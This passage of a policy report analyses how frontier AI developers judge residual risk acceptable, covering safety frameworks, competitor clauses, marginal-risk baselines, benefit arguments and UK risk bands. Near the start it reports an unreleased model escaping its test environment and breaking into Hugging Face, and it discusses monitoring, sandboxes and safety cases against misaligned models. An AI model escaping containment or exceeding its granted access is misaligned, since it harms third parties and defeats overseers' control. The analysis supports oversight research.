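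The exemption for development matters because a model can cause harm before anyone decides to release it. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test applied only at external release would have come too late to prevent this.

### Proportionality and the cost of safeguards

Google admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk is still developing. It considers proportionality central to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced a risk enough. It says a safeguard should be proportionate to the risk's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

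Google holds that a more dangerous model should have stronger safeguards, which few people would dispute. But it also counts the cost of a safeguard as a reason not to require it, so it can judge a risk acceptable because reducing that risk further would cost too much.

Google applies both principles in its recommendations for protecting model weights. The recommendations use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher levels protect against more capable thieves. Google's level 2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

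| What the model can do | Recommended security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological and similar weapons | 2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but those who would gain most are unlikely to be highly capable thieves |
| Help with major cyberattacks | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm |
| Manipulate people on a large scale | 2+ | Harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
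| Substantially accelerate AI progress | 3 | A thief could build more powerful models, but would lack the surrounding systems |
| Fully automate a team of AI researchers | 4 | Theft could be catastrophic, so exceptional security is worth a substantial cost |

In the cyberattack row, Google decides to accept some risk. It recognises that well-resourced states might want such a model, but recommends a security level aimed mainly at other attackers. It says the harm to innovation from higher security is probably not warranted. In the last row, the danger is great enough to outweigh that harm.

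These judgements may be right, but Google publishes no estimates that would let anyone check them. If stronger security cost $200 million a year and prevented an expected 20 deaths a year, the company would be paying $10 million for each death prevented. Whether that is proportionate depends on how much Google should be willing to pay to prevent a death, and it gives no figure for this. Google also bears much of the cost of safeguards that mostly protect people outside the company.

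Whether a safeguard seems proportionate also depends on how dangerous the developer thinks the model is. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reports that OpenAI later made new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing required. That much extra computing could easily have seemed disproportionate before the incident, when OpenAI underestimated the danger.

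### What OpenAI means by "sufficiently minimize"

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), OpenAI says it will not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. For a model with Critical capability, the same condition applies during development.

OpenAI staff first record what the model can do in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they identify the plausible ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each. For every safeguard, they choose how to measure its effectiveness and set a minimum result. They record this in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk and any notable limitations.

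OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report. It can recommend deployment, request more testing, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and suggest better ones or a more limited release. It also considers the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI lists three claims that could show that a route to harm through deliberate misuse is blocked: users cannot get the dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks, monitors will catch misusers in time, or only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI must support at least one of these claims for each plausible known route. A model that would help a malicious chemist could therefore pass if OpenAI showed that no such chemist could get an account.

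OpenAI has a separate list of claims for harm that a misaligned model might cause on its own. Staff might argue that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, that its values or obedience to instructions rule out the harm, that people and other AI systems would stop it, or that it lacks the access it would need. Some of these claims are much harder to support than others. Engineers can check whether a model has an internet connection, but evidence that it would apply human values in an unfamiliar situation can only be indirect.

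Minimum results for individual safeguards could make "sufficiently" precise, but the framework gives no values for them. It only suggests measurements, such as the effort testers need to defeat a safeguard or the time the company takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. Some of the claims also use undefined standards. For example, monitors must catch malicious users before those users cause "an unacceptable scale of harm", and a well-aligned model must show "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception.

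OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the revision introduced stronger requirements for sufficiently minimizing risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance, and so commit the company to little. The revision did add steps that staff must complete and document, but the objection still holds because they can complete every step with weak evidence.

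Suppose that OpenAI required a safeguard to stop at least 95% of attacks. If testers made 59 independent attempts and all failed, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the safeguard met this requirement, because one that stopped only 95% of attacks would stop all 59 less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). To claim with the same confidence that the safeguard stops 99.9% of attacks, the testers would need to make 2,995 attempts and have all of them fail. Either way, OpenAI could report that its testers had found no way through, but the second result would be far more reassuring. Both calculations assume that real attackers are no better than the testers.

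#### The missing standard for Critical models

The 2025 framework has a larger gap at the Critical level, where OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards would be adequate, so it promised to halt further development until it had specified them. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. Its announcement linked to the April 2025 framework and described the stronger safeguards that Astra required. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before the model came, but it does not appear to have published a new version by late November.

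OpenAI changed its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate stages for research, employee use and external release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, isolated computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. As the model gains more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and reach.

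This covers the early stages that Google's release test leaves out. Using several layers also means that one failure need not cause harm. If three layers each miss one dangerous action in ten, and they fail independently, all three will miss one in 1,000. But a single mistake can weaken several layers at once. For example, if staff underestimate a model, they may give it a weak sandbox and leave its monitoring switched off. If a mistake like this disabled all three layers in one case in 100, the combined failure rate would be about 1 in 91, or 11 times as high. A developer therefore needs evidence about how its safeguards fail together as well as how well each works alone.

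### OpenAI's risk tiers and written justification

OpenAI describes the acceptance decision again in section 2.3 of its Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026). OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document applies relevant parts of it to the law's requirements.

OpenAI says that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model, but the published version contains tiers of ability instead of probabilities. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model helps with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. One form of Tier 3 is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

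When OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk, it considers the tiers along with the scale and probability of harm, the adequacy of its safeguards and "appropriate safety margins". It does not label any tier unacceptable or attach fixed safeguards to one, unlike High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. It has not developed tiers for harmful manipulation because it thinks monitoring after release may be a better way to handle that danger.

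OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, which is a slightly different decision from whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Staff consider all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. This is sensible when a test may be faulty, but it also means that OpenAI doesn't have to conclude, at any particular score, that a model has reached the threshold.

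The safety margins also apply mainly to capability, and OpenAI gives its "cannot rule out" rule as an example. In engineering, a margin is the distance between the expected load and the limit. If the limit for the pathogen risk were 1 in 50,000 a year, a fivefold margin would mean aiming for 1 in 250,000. OpenAI states no limit on residual risk, so nobody can calculate the size of its margin on that risk.

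If OpenAI finds that residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, it does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. If it accepts the risk, it documents a justification, which must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. One such condition is presumably the discovery of a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards at once.

OpenAI does not promise to publish that document, but it does promise to publish details of its assessments in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, or in similar reports. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also publishes its reasoning for major deployment decisions, though it may summarise or redact material on safeguards and test results to protect safety or intellectual property. The public therefore cannot tell how closely the published explanation follows the internal justification.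 Outsiders would find it particularly useful to know which conditions would invalidate the decision, because they could watch for them.

OpenAI will update its report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It may decide not to if, for example, the model's capabilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

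### Other developers, and a pass mark at xAI

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025 that relied on similar judgements. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of its catastrophic scenarios. It would withhold a model that gave significant help towards such a scenario until safeguards reduced the risk to a "moderate" level. Microsoft promised to pause if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, and Amazon promised not to deploy a model above a critical threshold without appropriate safeguards. Meta's rule was the most informative because it stated what the safeguards had to achieve. Meta has since issued a fuller framework.

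xAI took a different approach in its 2025 policy, which set a numerical criterion for deployment. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, meaning questions that it was supposed to refuse. Unlike Google or OpenAI, xAI had named a test result that would count as failure. The company has published a fuller framework since then, so the number should not be taken as its current rule.

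The number measured how a model performed on a test, which is different from the risk of harm. Consider a model that answers exactly 1 in 20 restricted questions. If someone makes 20 independent attempts to get an answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

If a model has a 1 in 20 chance of answering a question it should refuse, the chance of getting an answer at least once in 60 attempts is about 95%, assuming the attempts are independent. But a model might always refuse the same 19 questions and always answer the twentieth. Repeating any of the first 19 would then achieve nothing, while someone who needed the twentieth answer would get it immediately.

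The consequences also depend on what the person needs. Suppose that building a weapon requires answers to ten different restricted questions. With one attempt at each, the chance of obtaining all ten is about 1 in 10 trillion. With 60 attempts at each, it is about 62%. The danger therefore depends on how many times a person can try, even when the answer rate stays the same. To estimate the risk from the test result, xAI would also have to know how many people might try, whether its monitors would stop them, and what they could do with the answers.

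The choice of questions also matters, because a developer could meet the criterion more easily by including many crude requests that any well-trained model refuses. In 2025, OpenAI stopped using a related method, which judged safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model. It called that method flawed and said it would assess each safeguard more thoroughly. OpenAI's new approach covers more of what determines the risk, but xAI's simple pass mark made it easier to see when a model had failed.

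### What a safety case must prove

A developer could use a safety case to combine a thorough assessment with a clear reason for its decision. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a complete case, the developer states its claim and where it applies, explains why the evidence supports it, and addresses the strongest reasons for doubt. The developer must revise the case when the system or its use changes.

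Google requires safety cases only at its critical capability levels. A safety case for a misuse risk may draw on the same considerations as the release test. If new evidence materially changes the case after release, Google sends the case back to the governance body.

OpenAI wants to extend the method to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

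A simplified case for the pathogen example might run as follows:

1. The only people who could use the model to release a pathogen are its ordinary users, employees and anyone who steals the weights.
2. Security measures and staff checks make the risk from employees and thieves negligible.
3. Without further safeguards, ordinary users would cause a release with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year.
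4. The safeguards reduce that probability by 95%.
5. Therefore the residual risk is about 1 in 20,000 a year.
6. A risk of 1 in 20,000 a year is acceptable.
7. Therefore the model's residual risk is acceptable.

Each of the first four steps needs its own evidence. Security tests could support the second, and attempts to defeat the safeguards could support the fourth. The third would rest largely on expert estimates, since nobody can test it by experiment. The first may be the hardest to establish, because the developer must show that it has not overlooked a route to harm. For instance, its list of routes would be incomplete if a model could act without instructions from any person.

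If all four are true, then step 5 is true as well. That still does not establish step 6, because no test of the model can show how much risk it is acceptable for a company to impose on others. Two reviewers could agree on every technical finding and still disagree about whether to release the model.

The terminology can obscure the decision about how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are "safe enough", which it treats as equivalent to not posing "unacceptable risk". This clarifies what a safety case should establish but does not set a limit on risk.

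A developer that leaves step 6 unstated can also call the risk acceptable on worse evidence. If tests showed that the safeguards stopped only 80% of attempts, the developer could change the residual risk in step 5 to 1 in 5,000, four times higher, and keep the same conclusion. If it had committed beforehand to a limit of 1 in 50,000, both versions of the case would fail, and the model could pass only if the safeguards stopped at least 98% of attempts.

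## Justifying risk by comparison with rivals and by benefits

A developer without a fixed risk limit needs another reason to call a risk acceptable. Some developers argue that a release adds little danger because similar models are already available, and others that a model's benefits outweigh its dangers. Either argument can support a release that would exceed a fixed limit such as 1 in 50,000 a year.

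### What the competitor clauses allow

Google's staff consider other companies' models in the release test, including how well those companies have protected them. Google doesn't specify how much a badly protected rival model should count in a new model's favour. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, staff similarly consider what a model adds to existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models", whose weights anyone can download. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that this makes Microsoft's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

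Some companies go further and allow themselves to weaken their safeguards in response to a rival. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, distinguishes this from ordinary marginal-risk analysis, which asks how much a model adds to what someone could do without AI. The brief describes the ordinary approach as generally sensible, but advises against accepting comparison with competitors as a best practice without much more analysis and public discussion.

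OpenAI included an explicit clause of this kind in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, provided that it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
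- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Having better safeguards than the rival does not ensure that the overall risk stays the same. Suppose that people trying to release a pathogen with an unprotected model would succeed with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. A rival's safeguards stop half of them, so its model alone creates a risk of 1 in 2,000. OpenAI's equally capable model stops 95%. If everyone tries both models, and the two sets of safeguards fail independently, the share of people who get through at least one is

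1 − (0.5 × 0.95) = 0.525.

The total risk is then about 1 in 1,905 a year, of which OpenAI's model has added only 1 in 40,000. Now suppose that OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they stop 60% of attempts, which is still better than the rival's 50%. The share becomes 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7, and the total risk rises by a third, to about 1 in 1,429.

However, if everyone who could defeat OpenAI's weaker safeguards could also defeat the rival's, the total stays at 1 in 2,000 whether OpenAI stops 95% of attempts or 60%. To apply its clause properly, OpenAI would therefore need to know how much the two groups of successful attackers overlap, which is much harder to find out than which model refuses more often.

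The rival's model may also change. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model, which people reach only through its servers, but cannot effectively withdraw one whose weights are public. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards because of a closed rival model and the rival then fixed that model, the justification would no longer hold, but none of OpenAI's conditions requires it to restore the old safeguards.

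### Baselines that move

Justifying risk by comparison depends heavily on which baseline a developer chooses. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers use different baselines: human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Without a shared baseline, two companies can both report a small marginal risk but mean different things by it.

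*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers do not consistently specify which type they use. In the pathogen example at the start of this report, switching from a pre-AI to a post-AI baseline cut a model's added risk from 1 in 25,000 a year to 1 in 100,000, although the model and its safeguards were unchanged.

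A post-AI baseline also rises with each release. Suppose that every developer considers a release acceptable if it adds no more than 10% to the risk it finds. After five releases in turn, the total is

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.61

times the original level, an increase of 61%, even though no company added more than 10%. The table compares this rule with two that use a fixed starting level.

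| Rule for each release | Total risk after 5 releases | Total risk after 20 releases |
|---|---|---|
| May add 10% to the current level | 1.61 times the original | 6.7 times the original |
| May add 10% of the original level | 1.5 times the original | 3 times the original |
| May not take the total more than 10% above the original level | 1.1 times the original | 1.1 times the original |

A fixed baseline slows the growth but does not stop it if each developer considers only its own model. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 and Google's with a world without generative AI both have this weakness. Only the rule in the last row caps the total, and no company can apply it alone, because the first release could leave no allowance for the other four.

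The table applies only if the added risks do not overlap. If the same people could misuse any of the models, the total would grow more slowly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It especially criticizes justifying one open-weights release by comparison with the last, since every earlier model remains available.

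Percentages can also hide the size of an increase. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. Under the first rule in the table, the fifth release adds almost 1.5 times as much risk as the first, although both count as 10% increases.

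European transport regulation avoids this growth with a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". A new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, so five releases that met this standard would add nothing. The comparison also suits transport better than AI, because a new train often replaces an old one. A new AI model usually joins its competitors on the market, so it can be as safe as each of them and still increase the total risk.

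Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone noticing. The GovAI brief adds that standards could instead collapse suddenly, if one company's weak safeguards lead many others to lower theirs at once. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits this only partly, because if every company had the same clause, all of them could still lower their safeguards most of the way to the weakest company's level.

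Developers might also include rivals' unreleased models in the comparison. Koessler and her co-authors worry that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A company can test a rival's released model to check the comparison, but it has no such check on a forecast of what rivals will release. The forecast may even come true because several companies act on it.

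### When holding back makes a difference

Defenders of comparison can reasonably reply that if a rival's model will stay on the market regardless, one developer's restraint may hardly lower the total risk. In the OpenAI example, withholding the well-protected model would reduce the risk only from 1 in 1,905 to 1 in 2,000, or by about 5%, and everyone who would have used the model for good purposes would lose it.

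This reasoning fails when all the developers rely on it. If two companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, anyone who wants to cause harm can use either one. Withdrawing a single model changes nothing, so each company can truthfully claim that it adds no risk. Yet withdrawing both would remove all of the risk from those models, so the separate claims don't show what the companies should do together.

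Accident risks add up even when misuse risks would not. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with laboratories that do gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. In its example, ten laboratories operate independently, each so careless that it has a 1% chance per month of causing a pandemic. The chance that at least one causes a pandemic in a given month is 9.6%. Closing one laboratory lowers that to 8.6%, which removes nearly all of the 1% risk it would pose on its own, so the carelessness of the other nine hardly affects how much danger it adds.

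A model that might escape its developer's control resembles the laboratory in this respect, because a rival's unreliable model does not make the developer's own less likely to fail. Koessler and her co-authors likewise recommend using marginal risk mainly for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for new ones such as rogue AI.

The LessWrong post argues that, with between three and ten frontier developers, each company's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply to *marginal risk is bs* disputes this with a deliberately simple model. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first system to reach that level decides what happens. The chance of catastrophe is

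(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 ≈ 89%.

If one developer drops out, the total risk falls to (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 ≈ 86%. That developer's marginal risk is therefore about 3 percentage points, or one thirty-first of the original total.

The reply is correct about this case, but the result depends on the probabilities. If each developer had only a 1% chance of building such a system, one developer dropping out would reduce the danger by about a third, roughly as the post claims. One company's restraint makes the least difference when catastrophe is almost certain even if that company stops. A developer that relies on this argument may be right that stopping would achieve little, but it can hardly call that level of risk acceptable.

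For misuse, comparing a new model's risk with that of a rival's model is sound if the rival's model will remain available, the same people could succeed with it, and the new release will not lead other companies to weaken their safeguards or speed up. Critics of the comparison are right if any of these conditions fails, or if several companies could hold back together.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral promise

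Anthropic overhauled its policy because of the problem of acting alone. Under versions 1 and 2, it had promised to keep the risks from its own models below acceptable levels. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company acknowledged that this promise had applied regardless of what other developers did. It replaced the promise with plans for its own conduct and separate recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

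Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reports that version 2 of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection and so created a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Mowshowitz reads this as an emergency exception to a general rule of holding back.

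Anthropic justified the change with a collective-action argument. It said the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. As a result, the world could be less safe than if that developer had continued. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

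The argument depends on how long a pause lasts and how close the competitors are. A company could pause for three months and still have the most capable model if it had a two-year lead, but not if it were three weeks ahead. Anthropic's claim about losing influence is strongest when the pause is long and competitors are close, but the policy contains no estimate of how long a pause would last or how close competitors are.

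In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three more practical reasons:

- Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
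- Government action on AI safety had been slow, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

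Anthropic could have kept the old structure of its policy by defining future safeguards loosely enough that it could meet them, but it said this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Instead, it changed the rule openly, before its models reached the highest levels. This at least made clear which commitments it had dropped.

The difference between Anthropic's own plans and its industry recommendations grows as models become more capable. For models that help amateurs make known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations continuously. For models that automate AI research, it recommends that a developer make a strong case that neither state-backed teams nor a malicious insider, even the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause catastrophe. For these models, Anthropic itself plans security research projects, comprehensive records of AI development, tests of the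 model's behaviour and public reporting. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

#### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but made them conditional on its competitors. Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists three scenarios. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

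| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
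| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation it described when explaining why it had changed the policy. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the table, but does not commit to doing so.

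Anthropic's commitments also differ from OpenAI's clause in their default. OpenAI starts with a requirement that it may relax after confirming that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic binds itself only when it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. This difference matters most when evidence about competitors is poor, which Anthropic expects to be common, because OpenAI's safeguards then stay in place while Anthropic's promise to delay may never take effect.

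#### The dispute over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, publicly supported the revision. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky considers specific commitments a mistaken strategy and prefers aspirational goals. He thinks a safety target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The old policy had pushed Anthropic to build strong defences against its models helping with biological weapons, which took coordinated work across the company. But he thinks Anthropic could not have protected a model from state-backed thieves in time without pausing development or doing something close to it.

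Karnofsky also thinks that impossible requirements distort risk assessment. If finding that a model is dangerous would force the company to stop, its staff are under pressure to find that the model is below the threshold. Removing the automatic consequence should let them report risks more honestly. He doubts that a unilateral pause would be a useful warning, because he expects other developers to treat it as an opportunity and the public to find Anthropic alarmist. He accepts that such a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone can specify them in advance.

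The point about honesty is somewhat persuasive, though it applies to any rule with serious consequences. Without such a rule, staff may report a danger more candidly, but management has less reason to act on it. Karnofsky's argument therefore holds only if public goals and published risk assessments put enough pressure on the company to replace the old promise.

Mowshowitz objects mainly that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He says this will make it harder for others to trust Anthropic, and harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate. He writes that from now on there are "no commitments, only statements of intent". He still credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, and says practically nobody wants it to pause senselessly just because it once promised to. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to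 abandon it, but that a company that breaks its promises should answer for it.

Appendix A still requires Anthropic to delay when it has a clear lead, so Mowshowitz exaggerates in describing the company as willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless others have explicitly committed to hold back. His description is much more accurate for a close race, where the policy has changed substantially. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival's conduct had created a serious risk. Under version 3, Anthropic needs no such exception because it has not promised an acceptable level of risk.

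The two sides also disagree about what made the old policy useful. Anthropic reports that it led to stronger safeguards, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and helped inform early laws. Mowshowitz takes this as evidence for keeping commitments that are hard to break, since they seem to have produced the results Anthropic values. Anthropic can answer that the achievable parts of the policy produced those results. The two explanations are hard to separate because the requirements Anthropic met were part of a policy that also included the threat of a pause.

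### The benefit argument

Now that Anthropic has dropped its unilateral promise, it relies more openly on benefits when deciding whether risks are acceptable. It now publishes general risk reports every three to six months, in which it must explain whether "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". Other developers also refer to benefits. Ziosi and her co-authors note that Meta's 2025 framework pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments.

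Anthropic must still estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This is an important guard against the boiling-frog problem, because it makes the total risk harder to overlook when each model adds only a little. But the rule covers only what Anthropic reports, so the company may acknowledge a high risk and still continue if it concludes that the benefits outweigh it.

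If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must answer further questions. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also set out any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. When the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and a separate trust must also approve the report.

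These requirements do not set a baseline for the benefits. In this report's earlier example, a model was expected to cause 500 deaths a year but saved 5,000 lives by speeding up medical research. If a rival's model is already available, four-fifths of the misuse would have happened anyway, so the new model adds 100 expected deaths. Much of the research would probably have happened anyway too. If that share is also four-fifths, the new model saves 1,000 additional lives, and the ratio of benefit to harm is still 10 to 1. A developer that counted only the added deaths but all 5,000 saved lives would report a ratio of 50 to 1.

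Some developers would justify their work mainly by its benefits rather than by marginal risk. One commenter on *marginal risk is bs* replied that people work on advanced AI because they think their participation improves the odds of a good future. This claim is hard to check, because a careful company might develop better safeguards and persuade others to use them, but it might also intensify the race and attract more investment to it. If a company gives safety research as a reason for staying at the frontier, outsiders need some evidence that the research reduces more risk than the company's participation creates.

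A finding that benefits exceed risks also does not show that the company chose the best option. Suppose that an extra safeguard would halve the expected deaths from 500 to 250, but would also block some useful work, reducing the lives saved from 5,000 to 4,950. The safeguard would raise the net gain from 4,500 lives to 4,700. But benefits would exceed risks with or without it, so a company that checked only for that could leave the safeguard out. To find the best option, the company would have to compare releasing the model now with releasing it later, to fewer people or with more protection.

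Even a full comparison may be unreliable for rare catastrophes. Ziosi and her co-authors consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, partly because it has trouble with harms that nobody can quantify. In the example above, the model passes as long as the chance of a release that kills ten million people is below 1 in 2,000 a year. If experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 200, expected deaths would range from 50 to 50,000 a year, and whether the model passed would depend on which estimate the company believed. Ziosi and her co-authors mention an alternative from climate and disaster planning, robust decision making, in which analysts test each option against many plausible futures, but they say its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

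### Who gains and who bears the risk

Anthropic says its test weighs benefits and costs to the world as a whole, but the gains go first to the company, its investors and its customers, and then to people who benefit from what the customers do. Anthropic has raised $65 billion since the policy changed, at a valuation of $965 billion. This does not show that its judgement about risk is wrong, but the company gains from judging the risk acceptable, while many of the people exposed to that risk gain nothing from its sales.

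In this example, the benefits would be shared less widely than the risk if the 5,000 saved lives were spread evenly among one billion people with access to the new medicines, while all eight billion people faced the same risk from a pandemic.

| | People with access (1 billion) | Everyone else (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of being saved | 1 in 200,000 | None |
| Yearly chance of being killed | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 16 million |
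| Expected deaths a year | About 62 | About 438 |

People with access are 80 times as likely to be saved as killed, but seven in eight of the expected deaths are among people who receive no benefit. The company can correctly report that the model saves ten times as many people as it kills, but its risk would be unacceptable under Fischhoff's test because most people are worse off.

This result would change if more people had access to the medicines, if models were cheaper, or if poorer countries had help defending themselves against outbreaks. A developer could therefore make the same risk easier to justify by changing who benefits. Anthropic's policy does not require its risk reports to break down the benefits and risks by group, so a report could meet every requirement without showing how they are distributed.

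If one company has already created a danger and a second adds only a little to it, that does not make people without access to either company's model any better off. Neither company asked for their consent, and the first company's release does not count as consent to the second's.

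## Numerical limits on risk in other industries and proposals for AI

AI developers' policies do not state an acceptable level of risk, but regulators of factories, aircraft and nuclear power stations have published numerical limits. Some researchers propose similar limits for AI. Whether the regulators' limits suit AI depends on which kinds of accident they were meant to cover and why the regulators chose those levels.

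### Britain's three bands of risk

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands. The scheme grew out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who wrote the inquiry's report, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear stations. According to the resulting HSE document, he thought that public opinion should "underlie the evaluation of risk" and that the public had too little information to understand the basis for nuclear safety regulation.

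HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the bands to hazards in general.

| Band | One person's risk of death per year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity changes or stops, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically |
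| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

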